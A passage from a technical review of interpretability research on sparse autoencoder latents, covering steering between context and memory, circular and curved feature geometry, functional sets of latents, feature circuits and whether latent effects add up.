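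Editing several layers seems to help. KPI's eight latents for Gemma, spread over several layers, switched more answers together than any single latent did. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model selects its source over several layers. *REAL* (2025) applied SpARE's procedure to layers 5, 11 and 12 of Llama 3 8B as well as the usual 13 to 16, and reports substantial gains in accuracy. But neither result shows that the layers contribute different things, since the edits may all act on the same property.

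### The context knob

The main rival account of knowledge selection, which doesn't use an SAE, comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024). In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, they looked for one direction in one layer that determines whether a model answers from its context or from memory.

Their prompts contain a statement such as "Paris is in England", a question about where Paris is, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. The right answer is France if the model is told to ignore the context, and England if it is told to rely on it. They count a question as solved only if the model gets it right under both instructions, and call this measure pair accuracy. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples, using false passages about 23 kinds of fact, such as capital cities and the makers of products.

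To find the layer, Minder and colleagues ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the outputs of the attention heads at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the answer from the context became likely only after layer 24. They infer that the stream holds the choice of source by layer 16, and that later layers use this choice to retrieve the corresponding answer.

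They then trained a vector $u$ of length one at layer 16. During training, they replaced the stream's component along $u$ with the component from the run with the opposite instruction, and adjusted $u$ until this swap alone reversed the answer. To steer, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a constant $c$:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

They set the stream's value along $u$ to $c = 6$ for the context and $c = -6$ for memory. Switching to memory moves the stream by −8.6 if its value is 2.6, but by only −1 if its value is already −5. The size of the edit depends on the prompt, although its direction does not. Adapting an edit to the prompt, as SpARE does, therefore doesn't require a set of latents.

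Steering along $u$ gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the same model with the instruction and no steering. The vector also worked in versions of the model that had never trained on the task. In the ordinary chat version, it reached 73% without any examples in the prompt, far above what that version achieved from the instruction alone. In the base version with ten examples, it did better than in the fine-tuned model. It failed completely in the base version without examples, which Minder and colleagues attribute to that version not being trained to follow instructions.

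The same procedure found a direction in Gemma 2 9B and another in Mistral 7B, and each transferred to the untuned versions of its own model family. Llama versions that separated the two instructions more widely along $u$ were also better at the task (correlation 0.908).

Minder and colleagues' task differs from SpARE's in ways that favour a clean result. Their prompts, unlike SpARE's, state which source to use. The prompts come in pairs that are otherwise identical, so differences in subject matter or difficulty cancel out. They also train the vector to change the answer, while SpARE picks latents by correlation. $u$ still works when the prompt contains no instruction, which suggests that it doesn't represent only the instruction. The scores for $u$ are not comparable with SpARE's, because pair accuracy requires success in both directions on the same question.

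### One direction against SpARE

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared the two approaches on the same data. To compute a single direction, they ran a model on questions alone and on the same questions with a conflicting passage, then subtracted one average state from the other. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly by itself, including in four paraphrases, but answered from the passage when given one. They used the layer where the two averages differed most in direction, and added a multiple of the difference at the last token of the prompt. A positive multiple favours memory and a negative one favours the passage.

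The table gives the percentage of answers that matched only the wanted source. All four models are chat versions.

| | No steering | Context knob | SpARE | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers from memory** | | | | |
| NQSwap, Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 53.5 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| NQSwap, Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| NQSwap, Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 58.6 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| NQSwap, Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 52.1 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
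| Macnoise, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1 | 55.2 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| Macnoise, Qwen3 8B | 50.8 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B | 45.5 | 59.4 | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| Macnoise, Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 61.6 |
| **Answers from the passage** | | | | |
| NQSwap, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| NQSwap, Qwen3 8B | 36.7 | 46.1 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| NQSwap, Gemma 2 9B | 52.6 | 60.7 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
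| NQSwap, Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Macnoise, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 32.8 |
| Macnoise, Qwen3 8B | 22.2 | 27.4 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B | 25.4 | 32.5 | 42.4 | 40.6 |
| Macnoise, Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 28.6 | 29.2 | 31.1 |

The difference in averages beat SpARE in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and its average lead over all 16 was 1.8 points. SpARE beat the context knob in 14 of 16. Single-direction methods therefore did both better and worse than SpARE, so how researchers obtain a direction seems to matter more than whether they use one or many. Directions computed from randomly divided prompts had no effect.

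Given these results, SpARE's large lead over ActAdd may reflect a poor choice of vector for ActAdd more than a limit on what one vector can do. Lou and colleagues also add one fixed vector, but they compute it from matched questions instead of from cases sorted by the model's choice, and they tuned its strength on separate data. Their results call for some caution because they ran the rival methods themselves and accept a matching answer anywhere in the first 256 tokens.

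The direction they computed from this contrast could simply represent the presence of a passage. To check this, they also computed directions from irrelevant passages and from passages that agreed with the model's memory. Conflicting passages gave the strongest control. Even outside such conflicts, steering away from memory helped the models use retrieved documents and long conversation histories, and follow explicit rules. The direction may therefore represent a general reliance on what the prompt provides.

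For this function, one direction in one layer does about as well as hundreds of latents across several layers. This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis as they worded it. If no single latent matches the direction, the SAE has to build it from several, and that combination of latents carries the function even if the model uses only one variable.

### Circles

A line is enough to represent a choice between two sources, since it has only two values, but other quantities have a structure that does not fit on a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two smaller features that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, for example, and different dog breeds might never occur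 together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

A circle is the simplest example. Place the seven days at equal intervals around it, with Monday at (1, 0):

$$\text{day } k = \Big(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\Big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6$$

Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so that coordinate alone does not distinguish them. A tilted axis could give all seven days different values, but moving one day later would not always change the value by the same amount, because the week starts again after Sunday. On the circle, moving one day later is always a turn of about 51°.

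Engels and colleagues found such circles with SAEs. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would then have to be active for most days of the week. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. The researchers grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the stream from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

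They tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the token's entire state with one from a question about the other day. A plane found from the SAE's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. But GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly despite having the circle, so having the circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

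Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle is continuous, because "very early on Monday" shifts the representation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the shift has little to do with time. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction taken from the difference between early and late times changed it by one to two hours.

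Their results favour seven separate states arranged in a circle. One latent for each day could therefore identify all seven, which makes the weekday example less of a problem for single latents than it first appears. But separate latents would leave out the arrangement, in which Sunday is next to Monday.

### Counting characters

A clearer case is the number of characters in a line of text, a quantity with 150 values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. If a line may have 50 characters and already has 42, there is room for "tin" but not "aluminum". The model receives only tokens as input, so it has to keep track of how many characters each line contains.

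The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, and found ten latents that track the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and two or three are active at a time. No single latent represents the count by itself, and different latents work in different contexts. The average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace contains 95% of their variance. A curved shape like this in a low-dimensional space is often called a manifold. The ten latents were enough to closely reconstruct the curve.

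Removing the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but barely affected its other predictions. Replacing the average state for the true count with the average state for another count, in only these six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

A single direction contains enough information to predict the count very accurately, as a linear probe, which reads the stream along one direction, does ($R^2$ = 0.985). But Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single direction would limit what the model can do with the count. Placing 150 values on a line, far enough apart to distinguish, would require some states to be far longer than others, which transformers handle badly. A curve can keep the values apart at similar lengths.

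The other difficulty is comparing the count with the line width. Attention heads compare vectors by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, a head could only multiply them. A count of 47 on a 50-character line would give 2,350, and 30 on a 100-character line would give 3,000, so the product wouldn't show which line is nearly full. Suppose instead that each count and width is an angle on a circle, at 2° per character, and that the head rotates one circle by three characters. The first comparison then gives cos 0° = 1 and the second gives cos 134° = −0.69, so a high value means the line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do this with the actual curve, each with a different offset.

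*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in another model. A helix fitted the states fairly well for counts from 20 to 150 ($R^2$ = 0.69) but poorly when the range extended to 300 ($R^2$ = 0.18). A simple shape like this may therefore describe a representation over only part of its range.

The last step of Claude's calculation, deciding whether to break the line, is simpler. The model represents the room left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't. A single direction is enough to read off the decision, even though the quantities it depends on need several. Knowledge selection could work similarly. The model may use many dimensions to read the passage and recall its own answer, but only one to choose between them.

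### How autoencoders divide a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. In the first, a small, fixed group of latents has directions that together span the whole shape. The same latents are active at every point, and only their activation values change. In the second, latents tile the shape, each active in one region, as Claude's counting latents are.

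To see which happens in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They rebuilt shapes for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years from a growing number of latents, each time adding the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstructions kept improving well beyond the number of latents that compact capture would need, which is about the number of dimensions the shape has. The SAEs had mixed the two solutions, with many overlapping latents that each covered part of the shape. They call this dilution. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

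This is one reason steering with a single latent can fail. If the latent covers one region of a curve, adding more of its direction pushes the stream off the curve instead of along it. A latent that is active in only one region may also carry little information about the model's behaviour across all prompts, so a method that searches for a set by scoring latents separately, as SpARE does, could rank it low.

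Similar decoder directions are not a reliable guide either, although Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with them. Latents that span a shape may point in very different directions, and so may latents that cover distant parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together, using a model from physics. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, they fitted

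$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

The terms $b_i$ account for how often each latent is active. A positive $J_{ij}$ then means that two latents tend to be active together, and a negative $J_{ij}$ means that they tend to exclude each other. Latents that together span a shape should have positive values between them, and latents that tile it should have negative ones, so a strong value of either sign suggests that two latents belong to the same set.

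In a test on colours, days and temperatures, with three latents for each, this method grouped the latents correctly, while grouping them by similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

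## Do small sets of features carry out other functions?

Bhalla and colleagues' method groups latents that tend to be active together but does not test whether the groups have any function. Other researchers have ablated or amplified whole groups while a model copies, translates, recalls facts or makes verbs agree with their subjects. The latents in some of these groups seem to be near-copies of one another, but in other groups different latents do different parts of the task, which is a better reason to attribute the function to the set.

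### Copying, labelling, completing rules and translating

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B four tasks that it can solve only by following the prompt.

- Copying: a series of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that came next the first time.
- Labelling: the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, such as "find" to "produce" and "smell". The model then sees one set of triggers among other words and has to give its label.
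- Rule completion: the examples link invented words, as in "Every storpist is a stopin". The model has to complete the same rule for a new character.
- Translation: the prompt gives a few translated words and asks for another. The model also needs the vocabulary it learned in training.

For each task, they generated 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families. The prompts in a family share a template, a set of examples or a mapping. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so its accuracy before any ablation was 100%.

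They then looked for latents in three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, that read the residual stream after layer 12. A latent had to be active at the last token of at least 90% of all prompts, and also on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. These requirements rule out latents for particular words or answers, which would be active on only some prompts. Between 4 and 78 latents passed, depending on the task and the SAE.

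To test whether the model depends on these latents, Hoang and colleagues ablated each set at the last token and kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size whose latents were active about as often and as strongly. One of the SAEs, Matryoshka, is a variant of TopK that learns latents at several levels of detail.

| Task | SAE | Latents | Accuracy without the set (%) | Accuracy without a random set (%) |
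|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | ReLU | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 |
| Copying | TopK | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Copying | Matryoshka | 4 | 64.3 | 95.8 |
| Labelling | ReLU | 25 | 76.5 | 93.4 |
| Labelling | TopK | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Labelling | Matryoshka | 14 | 19.9 | 94.7 |
| Rule completion | ReLU | 78 | 71.3 | 94.4 |
| Rule completion | TopK | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Rule completion | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 |
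| Translation | ReLU | 27 | 89.9 | 98.7 |
| Translation | TopK | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |
| Translation | Matryoshka | 16 | 66.0 | 97.5 |

Removing each selected set had a larger effect than removing random sets. Removing nine TopK latents cut labelling accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random ones left it at 93.6% on average. This fills two gaps in the evidence from SpARE, which had no random control and did not show that the model relies on the identified latents to choose a source. But the random sets were probably not a perfect match, because the selected sets already contain most of the latents that are active on nearly every prompt.

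Hoang and colleagues point out that ablating a set jointly does not show that every member is necessary. One or two of the nine latents might account for most of the loss. Joint ablation also does not show that the set is specific to its task. In the TopK SAE, four of the five copying latents are also among the nine labelling latents. These four may serve a more general function, such as finding the relevant place earlier in the prompt, or they may respond to something common to all such prompts.

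### One latent, many effects on the output

Hoang and colleagues also asked whether a single latent changes the model's output in the same way on every prompt. They ablated latent $j$ on prompt $c$ and recorded the change in the logits, the scores that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits without latent } j - \text{logits with latent } j$$

They used the SAE's reconstruction in both cases, so that only the latent differed. They then scaled each change to a length of one, which gives a direction $v_i$ for each of $n$ prompts, and averaged the similarity between all pairs:

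$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If removing a latent always lowers the score of "France" and nothing else, $C_j$ is 1. If it lowers only the score of the word to be copied, which is different each time, the changes are at right angles and $C_j$ is 0. $C_j$ can also be low when the changes follow a simpler pattern. For example, if the changes on four prompts lie on one line but two point in each direction, $C_j$ is −⅓. Hoang and colleagues therefore tested for other patterns, including a single line, a few clusters of directions, and a subspace with few dimensions.

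They ran these tests on all the latents selected for the four tasks, 239 in total if latents selected for two tasks count twice. Only three had a consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few dimensions. Another 74 had effects spread over many dimensions, and the other 159 fitted none of these patterns.

For comparison, they studied latents tied to facts, using prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". They trained a mask to find the smallest set of latents whose values could be swapped between prompts to change only the country. For example, copying the values from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model answer "Japan" for Paris without changing the city's other properties, such as its language. The sets contained between 2,828 and 12,900 latents. Across the sets, 10,632 latents were active on enough prompts to analyse. Only 25 of these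 had a consistent direction, but about 19% had some low-dimensional structure, compared with about 1% of the latents for operations.

The result for operations makes sense, because a latent that helps the model copy has to favour "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. The latent's decoder direction is fixed, so ablating it always pushes the residual stream along the same line at layer 12. The later layers turn that push into a different change in the output on each prompt, so a latent can have one function without always promoting the same tokens. The same should be true of a latent that favours the passage over memory, since the passage contains a different answer each time. Looking up the tokens that a latent promotes would be a poor way to find either kind of latent.

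The contrast between facts and operations is harder to interpret because Hoang and colleagues selected the two groups by different rules. A latent for an operation had to be active on nearly every prompt, so it was certain to be active across many different answers. A latent for a fact might be active for only a few countries, and so affect a narrower range of words. The contrast also concerns only low-dimensional structure, since single directions were rare in both groups. Each analysis used at most 64 prompts per latent, and all the analyses were of one layer of one model.

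### Task vectors as sums of latents

Task vectors gave Zhao and colleagues a reason to expect small functional sets, but the original task vector studies did not break the vectors down into latents. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) broke them down for 23 tasks, including translation, antonyms and naming capitals, in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They mainly used the first version of Gemma 2B, and computed each task vector by averaging the residual stream at the arrows in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small".

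Passing a task vector directly through an SAE worked badly. The vector activated more than ten latents on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and its reconstruction steered the model less well than the original. One reason is that a task vector is an average over many tokens, so it differs from the individual vectors the SAE was trained on.

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore started from the SAE's activation values, $\theta$, and adjusted them to minimise

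$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the answers when it is given no examples and is steered with the vector rebuilt from $\theta$. The second term pushes the values of unhelpful latents to zero. In four models, this method removed 50–80% of the active latents while preserving most of the vector's effect.

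The researchers call some of the remaining latents executors. In ordinary text, an executor is most active just before the model would carry out the task. The antonym executor, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with examples, about 90% of the executors' total activation fell on the arrows.

When Kharlapenko and colleagues steered with one latent at a time, most executors improved the model's predictions on a single task or a few similar ones. Each task vector contained only a few such latents, and the others had weaker, less specific effects. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a few strong latents stood out in a longer list for knowledge selection.

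Several translation tasks shared a general translation latent, so the model also needed a latent for the language. The two latents do different things, and neither specifies the task alone. They are therefore closer to a true functional set than a group of latents that all have the same effect on the model.

The method shows that a few latents are enough to make the model perform a task, but not that the original task vector consists of them. Kharlapenko and colleagues optimised the latents' values for performance, and the result often worked better than the original vector. Evidence that the model needs these latents is weaker. When the researchers subtracted latents on prompts that did contain examples, the effects were much less task-specific, and latents unrelated to the task also mattered.

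They also found that another group of latents, which they call detectors, helps activate the executors. Detectors are active on the answers in the prompt's examples, where a task has been completed. Ablating a task's strongest detector, with attention patterns held fixed, substantially reduced the activation of its executor for most tasks. The exceptions were naming a person's profession and putting verbs into the "-ing" form. Learning a task from examples thus takes at least two kinds of latents, one to recognise the task and another to carry it out.

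### Modules for concepts and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of latents that extend across layers. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three examples, and kept the five most active latents per token in each layer. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activation values over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected group as a module.

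Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect when ablated. The researchers then matched modules to concepts and relations by hand. The concepts were countries or words, and the relations were what the prompts asked about them, such as a capital city or a translation. Published descriptions of the latents were often little help. None of the modules from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose description mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" contained latents described as being about Scotland.

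Ablation showed that the two kinds of module have different functions. When asked for the capital of China, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China module, its top answers were other capitals (Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin). Without the capital module, it no longer had a clear answer, and its top candidates were "the", "China" and "Beijing".

Deng and colleagues steered the model by ablating a module that matched the question and amplifying another in its place. They used questions worded differently from the prompts they had used to find the modules. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified module.

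| What they replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

In the most interesting test, the researchers replaced both the country and the relation. For a question about China's currency, they ablated the modules for China and currency and amplified those for Nigeria and capital. The model answered "Abuja" with a probability of 70%. Apparently the country and the relation are separate parts that can be recombined, at least for simple facts.

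The method did much worse on relations that apply to words in general. Replacing the relation alone never made the model give a synonym, an antonym or the past tense of a verb, and replacing the verb as well worked at most 2% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may represent these relations better, since Todd and colleagues' function vectors work well for antonyms and past tenses. But Kharlapenko and colleagues found an antonym latent in an earlier Gemma model, so the failure may lie in how Deng and colleagues build their modules. For example, they discard frequently active latents, even though ablating those latents made the model's output incoherent.

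Deng and colleagues also ran the single-latent baseline that the work on SpARE lacked. For each concept and relation, they used the latent whose ablation changed the output most. On country facts, steering with these single latents succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for the full modules. They conclude that concepts are distributed over many latents, but the single latents achieved most of the modules' effect.

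Like the sets that SpARE and KPI select, a module may contain several latents that represent the same property, because the method looks for highly correlated latents in adjacent layers. The China module spans nearly all the layers, so amplifying it may mostly reinforce the same signal. It is harder to explain by this duplication why most country (concept) modules begin in the first layer, while relation modules, such as those for capitals, currencies and languages, occupy roughly the second half of the network.

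Most modules were fairly specific. Ablating the country-fact modules left accuracy at about 100% on other country questions and 93% on translation. The verb modules were less specific, and ablating them lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

### Circuits and supernodes

Circuit researchers start from a behaviour and study which components produce it and how those components affect one another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model, when it chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

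They measured how much each latent matters by its indirect effect. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Run the model on "The teacher", but give latent $a$ the value it has on "The teachers". The indirect effect is the resulting change in $m$:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(\text{teacher} \mid a = a_{\text{teachers}}) - m(\text{teacher})$$

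Testing every latent this way would take too long. A faster estimate multiplies the change in the latent's value by the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes with $a$. If the value rises from 0 to 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten intermediate points. The latents with the largest effects become the nodes of a circuit, and a similar calculation finds the links between them. The SAEs' error terms can also be nodes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes even these faster methods as needing an impractical amount of computation for very large SAEs.

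To see how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and calculated its faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Eliminating this ability required ablating only a few nodes, compared with hundreds of neurons. The first comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because each error term counts as one node but is a vector that can carry a lot of information. The circuits performed much worse without the error terms for the residual stream.

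One circuit handles sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". The researchers sorted its 86 nodes by hand into groups. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the boundaries of the clause between subject and verb, and others promote the matching verb form. No single group could perform the whole task. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, because the researchers had kept it small enough to label.

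Removing sets of latents can also be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its output matched gender 87.4% of the time. After they ablated the latents that a person judged irrelevant to profession, its accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and its match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

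Circuits for more complex tasks are larger. Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted the method to their in-context learning tasks and needed about 500 nodes from the later layers to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6. When they limited the ablation to layers 11 and 12, where the detectors and executors are, 10 to 60 nodes were enough. The apparent size of a functional set therefore depends on how much of the computation one counts as part of the function.

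*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, developed at Anthropic, that draws an attribution graph of the steps a model takes on one prompt. Instead of SAEs, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers (the layers that contain its neurons) from a small number of active features, about a hundred per token. They then keep only the nodes that most affect the output, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so they group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

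In one example, an 18-layer model, given the N, completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote a feature group for writing that word's first letter in the right position. These groups promote features for writing "DAG". Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

A supernode, unlike a circuit, is a set of features that a researcher groups together because they look similar. The grouping makes the graph easier to read but does not show that the features function as a unit in the model. The links between supernodes are stronger evidence for a functional set, because producing the acronym depends on several groups with different roles.

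Others have tried to automate the grouping. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives descriptions of the features to a language model, which sorts them into supernodes. On two-step questions about capitals, it found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Deng and colleagues encountered misleading descriptions, which is a reason for caution with this approach. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* relies less on descriptions and groups features by how they respond to test prompts.

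### Groups that identify parts of speech

A group of latents can also represent a property without carrying out a function. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied how the latents of Llama 3 8B distinguish nouns, verbs, determiners and other parts of speech. They trained a simple classifier for each category on the latents of layer 30 and ranked the latents by how strongly they counted in favour of the category. They then took latents from the top of the list until 95% of the category's words activated at least one of them.

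Bondielli and colleagues found that no part of speech corresponded to a single latent. The groups of latents for all the parts of speech together contained 498 of the SAE's 131,072 latents, and 12% of the 498 belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 latents identified parts of speech with nearly 90% accuracy, about as well as one that used all 131,072. Accuracy fell to about 24% when the classifier used random latents instead.

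The selection rule allows different members of a group to activate on different words, so the group can cover more words than any single member does. Determiners and conjunctions generally needed fewer latents than nouns and verbs. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this mainly to vocabulary size, because a few latents for particular words can cover a category with few words. Such a group need not represent the abstract category "determiner".

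On new text, most groups were active on at least 95% of the words in their own category, but they were often active on other words too. In simple test sentences, the groups identified 94% of the correct categories, but only 19% of the categories they indicated were correct. A classifier that used only the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, was as accurate as one that used the SAE.

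This evidence concerns what an observer can read from the latents, not what the model does with them. Tiwari and colleagues found that latents aligned with a truth probe often had little influence on the model's answers, and the same could be true here. Bondielli and colleagues accept that only interventions could show whether Llama uses these groups to process grammar.

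## Do the effects of features add up when they are combined?

Intervening on a whole group of latents does not show how their individual effects combine. Suppose that removing any one of ten latents lowers a model's score for the passage's answer by 1 point. If removing all ten lowers it by 10, the individual effects add up to the total. If removing all ten lowers it by 2 or by 30, the individual effects do not predict the total. Zhao and colleagues' claim that a set jointly carries a function is compatible with all three outcomes. Joint ablations like those of Hoang and colleagues do not distinguish between them, because they measure only the total.

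An SAE's decoder is linear, so removing two latents changes the residual stream by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. The effects on the model's behaviour may not add up, though, because the later layers are not linear. Suppose a later neuron outputs only the part of its input above 1, and two latents each add 0.8 to that input, which is otherwise 0. Either latent alone produces an output of 0, but both together produce 0.6.

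Effects can also fail to add up because one component takes over when another is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, where attention heads help the model choose which of two names completes a sentence. The right name normally leads by 2.57 points. Ablating the three heads that usually supply the name reduces this lead by only 0.28, because backup heads supply it instead. Ablating all eleven heads, including the backups, reduces the lead by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

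### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, propose a measure of how far SAE latents depart from additivity. For a given prompt, they take the most active latents and remove different subsets of them, while holding everything else in the residual stream fixed, including the SAE's reconstruction error. Let $g(S)$ be the model's behaviour when only the latents in subset $S$ remain, for example the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They then look for the additive rule that best predicts $g(S)$ and calculate the share of the variance that it leaves unexplained:

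$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big(g(S) - \theta_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i\big)^2\Big]}{\text{Var}_S\big(g(S)\big)}$$

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is 0 if the effects add up perfectly and 1 if the individual effects explain nothing. The rule has a constant $\theta_0$ and one number $\theta_i$ per latent, and every subset of latents is equally likely.

With two latents, A and B, the only possible departure from additivity is the interaction

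$$\Delta = g(AB) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\varnothing), \qquad \text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\Delta^2}{16\,\text{Var}(g)}$$

The table works this out for four invented cases.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Variance | $\Delta$ | $\text{SAR}_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents reinforce each other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Either latent is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | −1 | 0.33 |
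| Exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −2 | 1 |

The exclusive or, which methods that score latents one at a time cannot detect, has the highest possible residual. In the second row, the two latents together have an effect of 3, which is 50% more than the sum of their separate effects, yet the residual is only 5%. The best additive rule gives each latent an effect of 1.5, the average of its effect without the other latent (1) and with it (2). With a constant of −0.25, this rule is never off by more than 0.25. An additive rule can therefore fit the subsets well, giving a low residual, even when ablating each latent by itself and adding up the results would give the wrong total.

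### Eighteen models and behaviours

Ma and colleagues measured the residual in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for six behaviours:

- copying a repeated name
- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing a gendered pronoun
- recalling a fact
- identifying the indirect object, as in the GPT-2 example
- judging which of two numbers is greater

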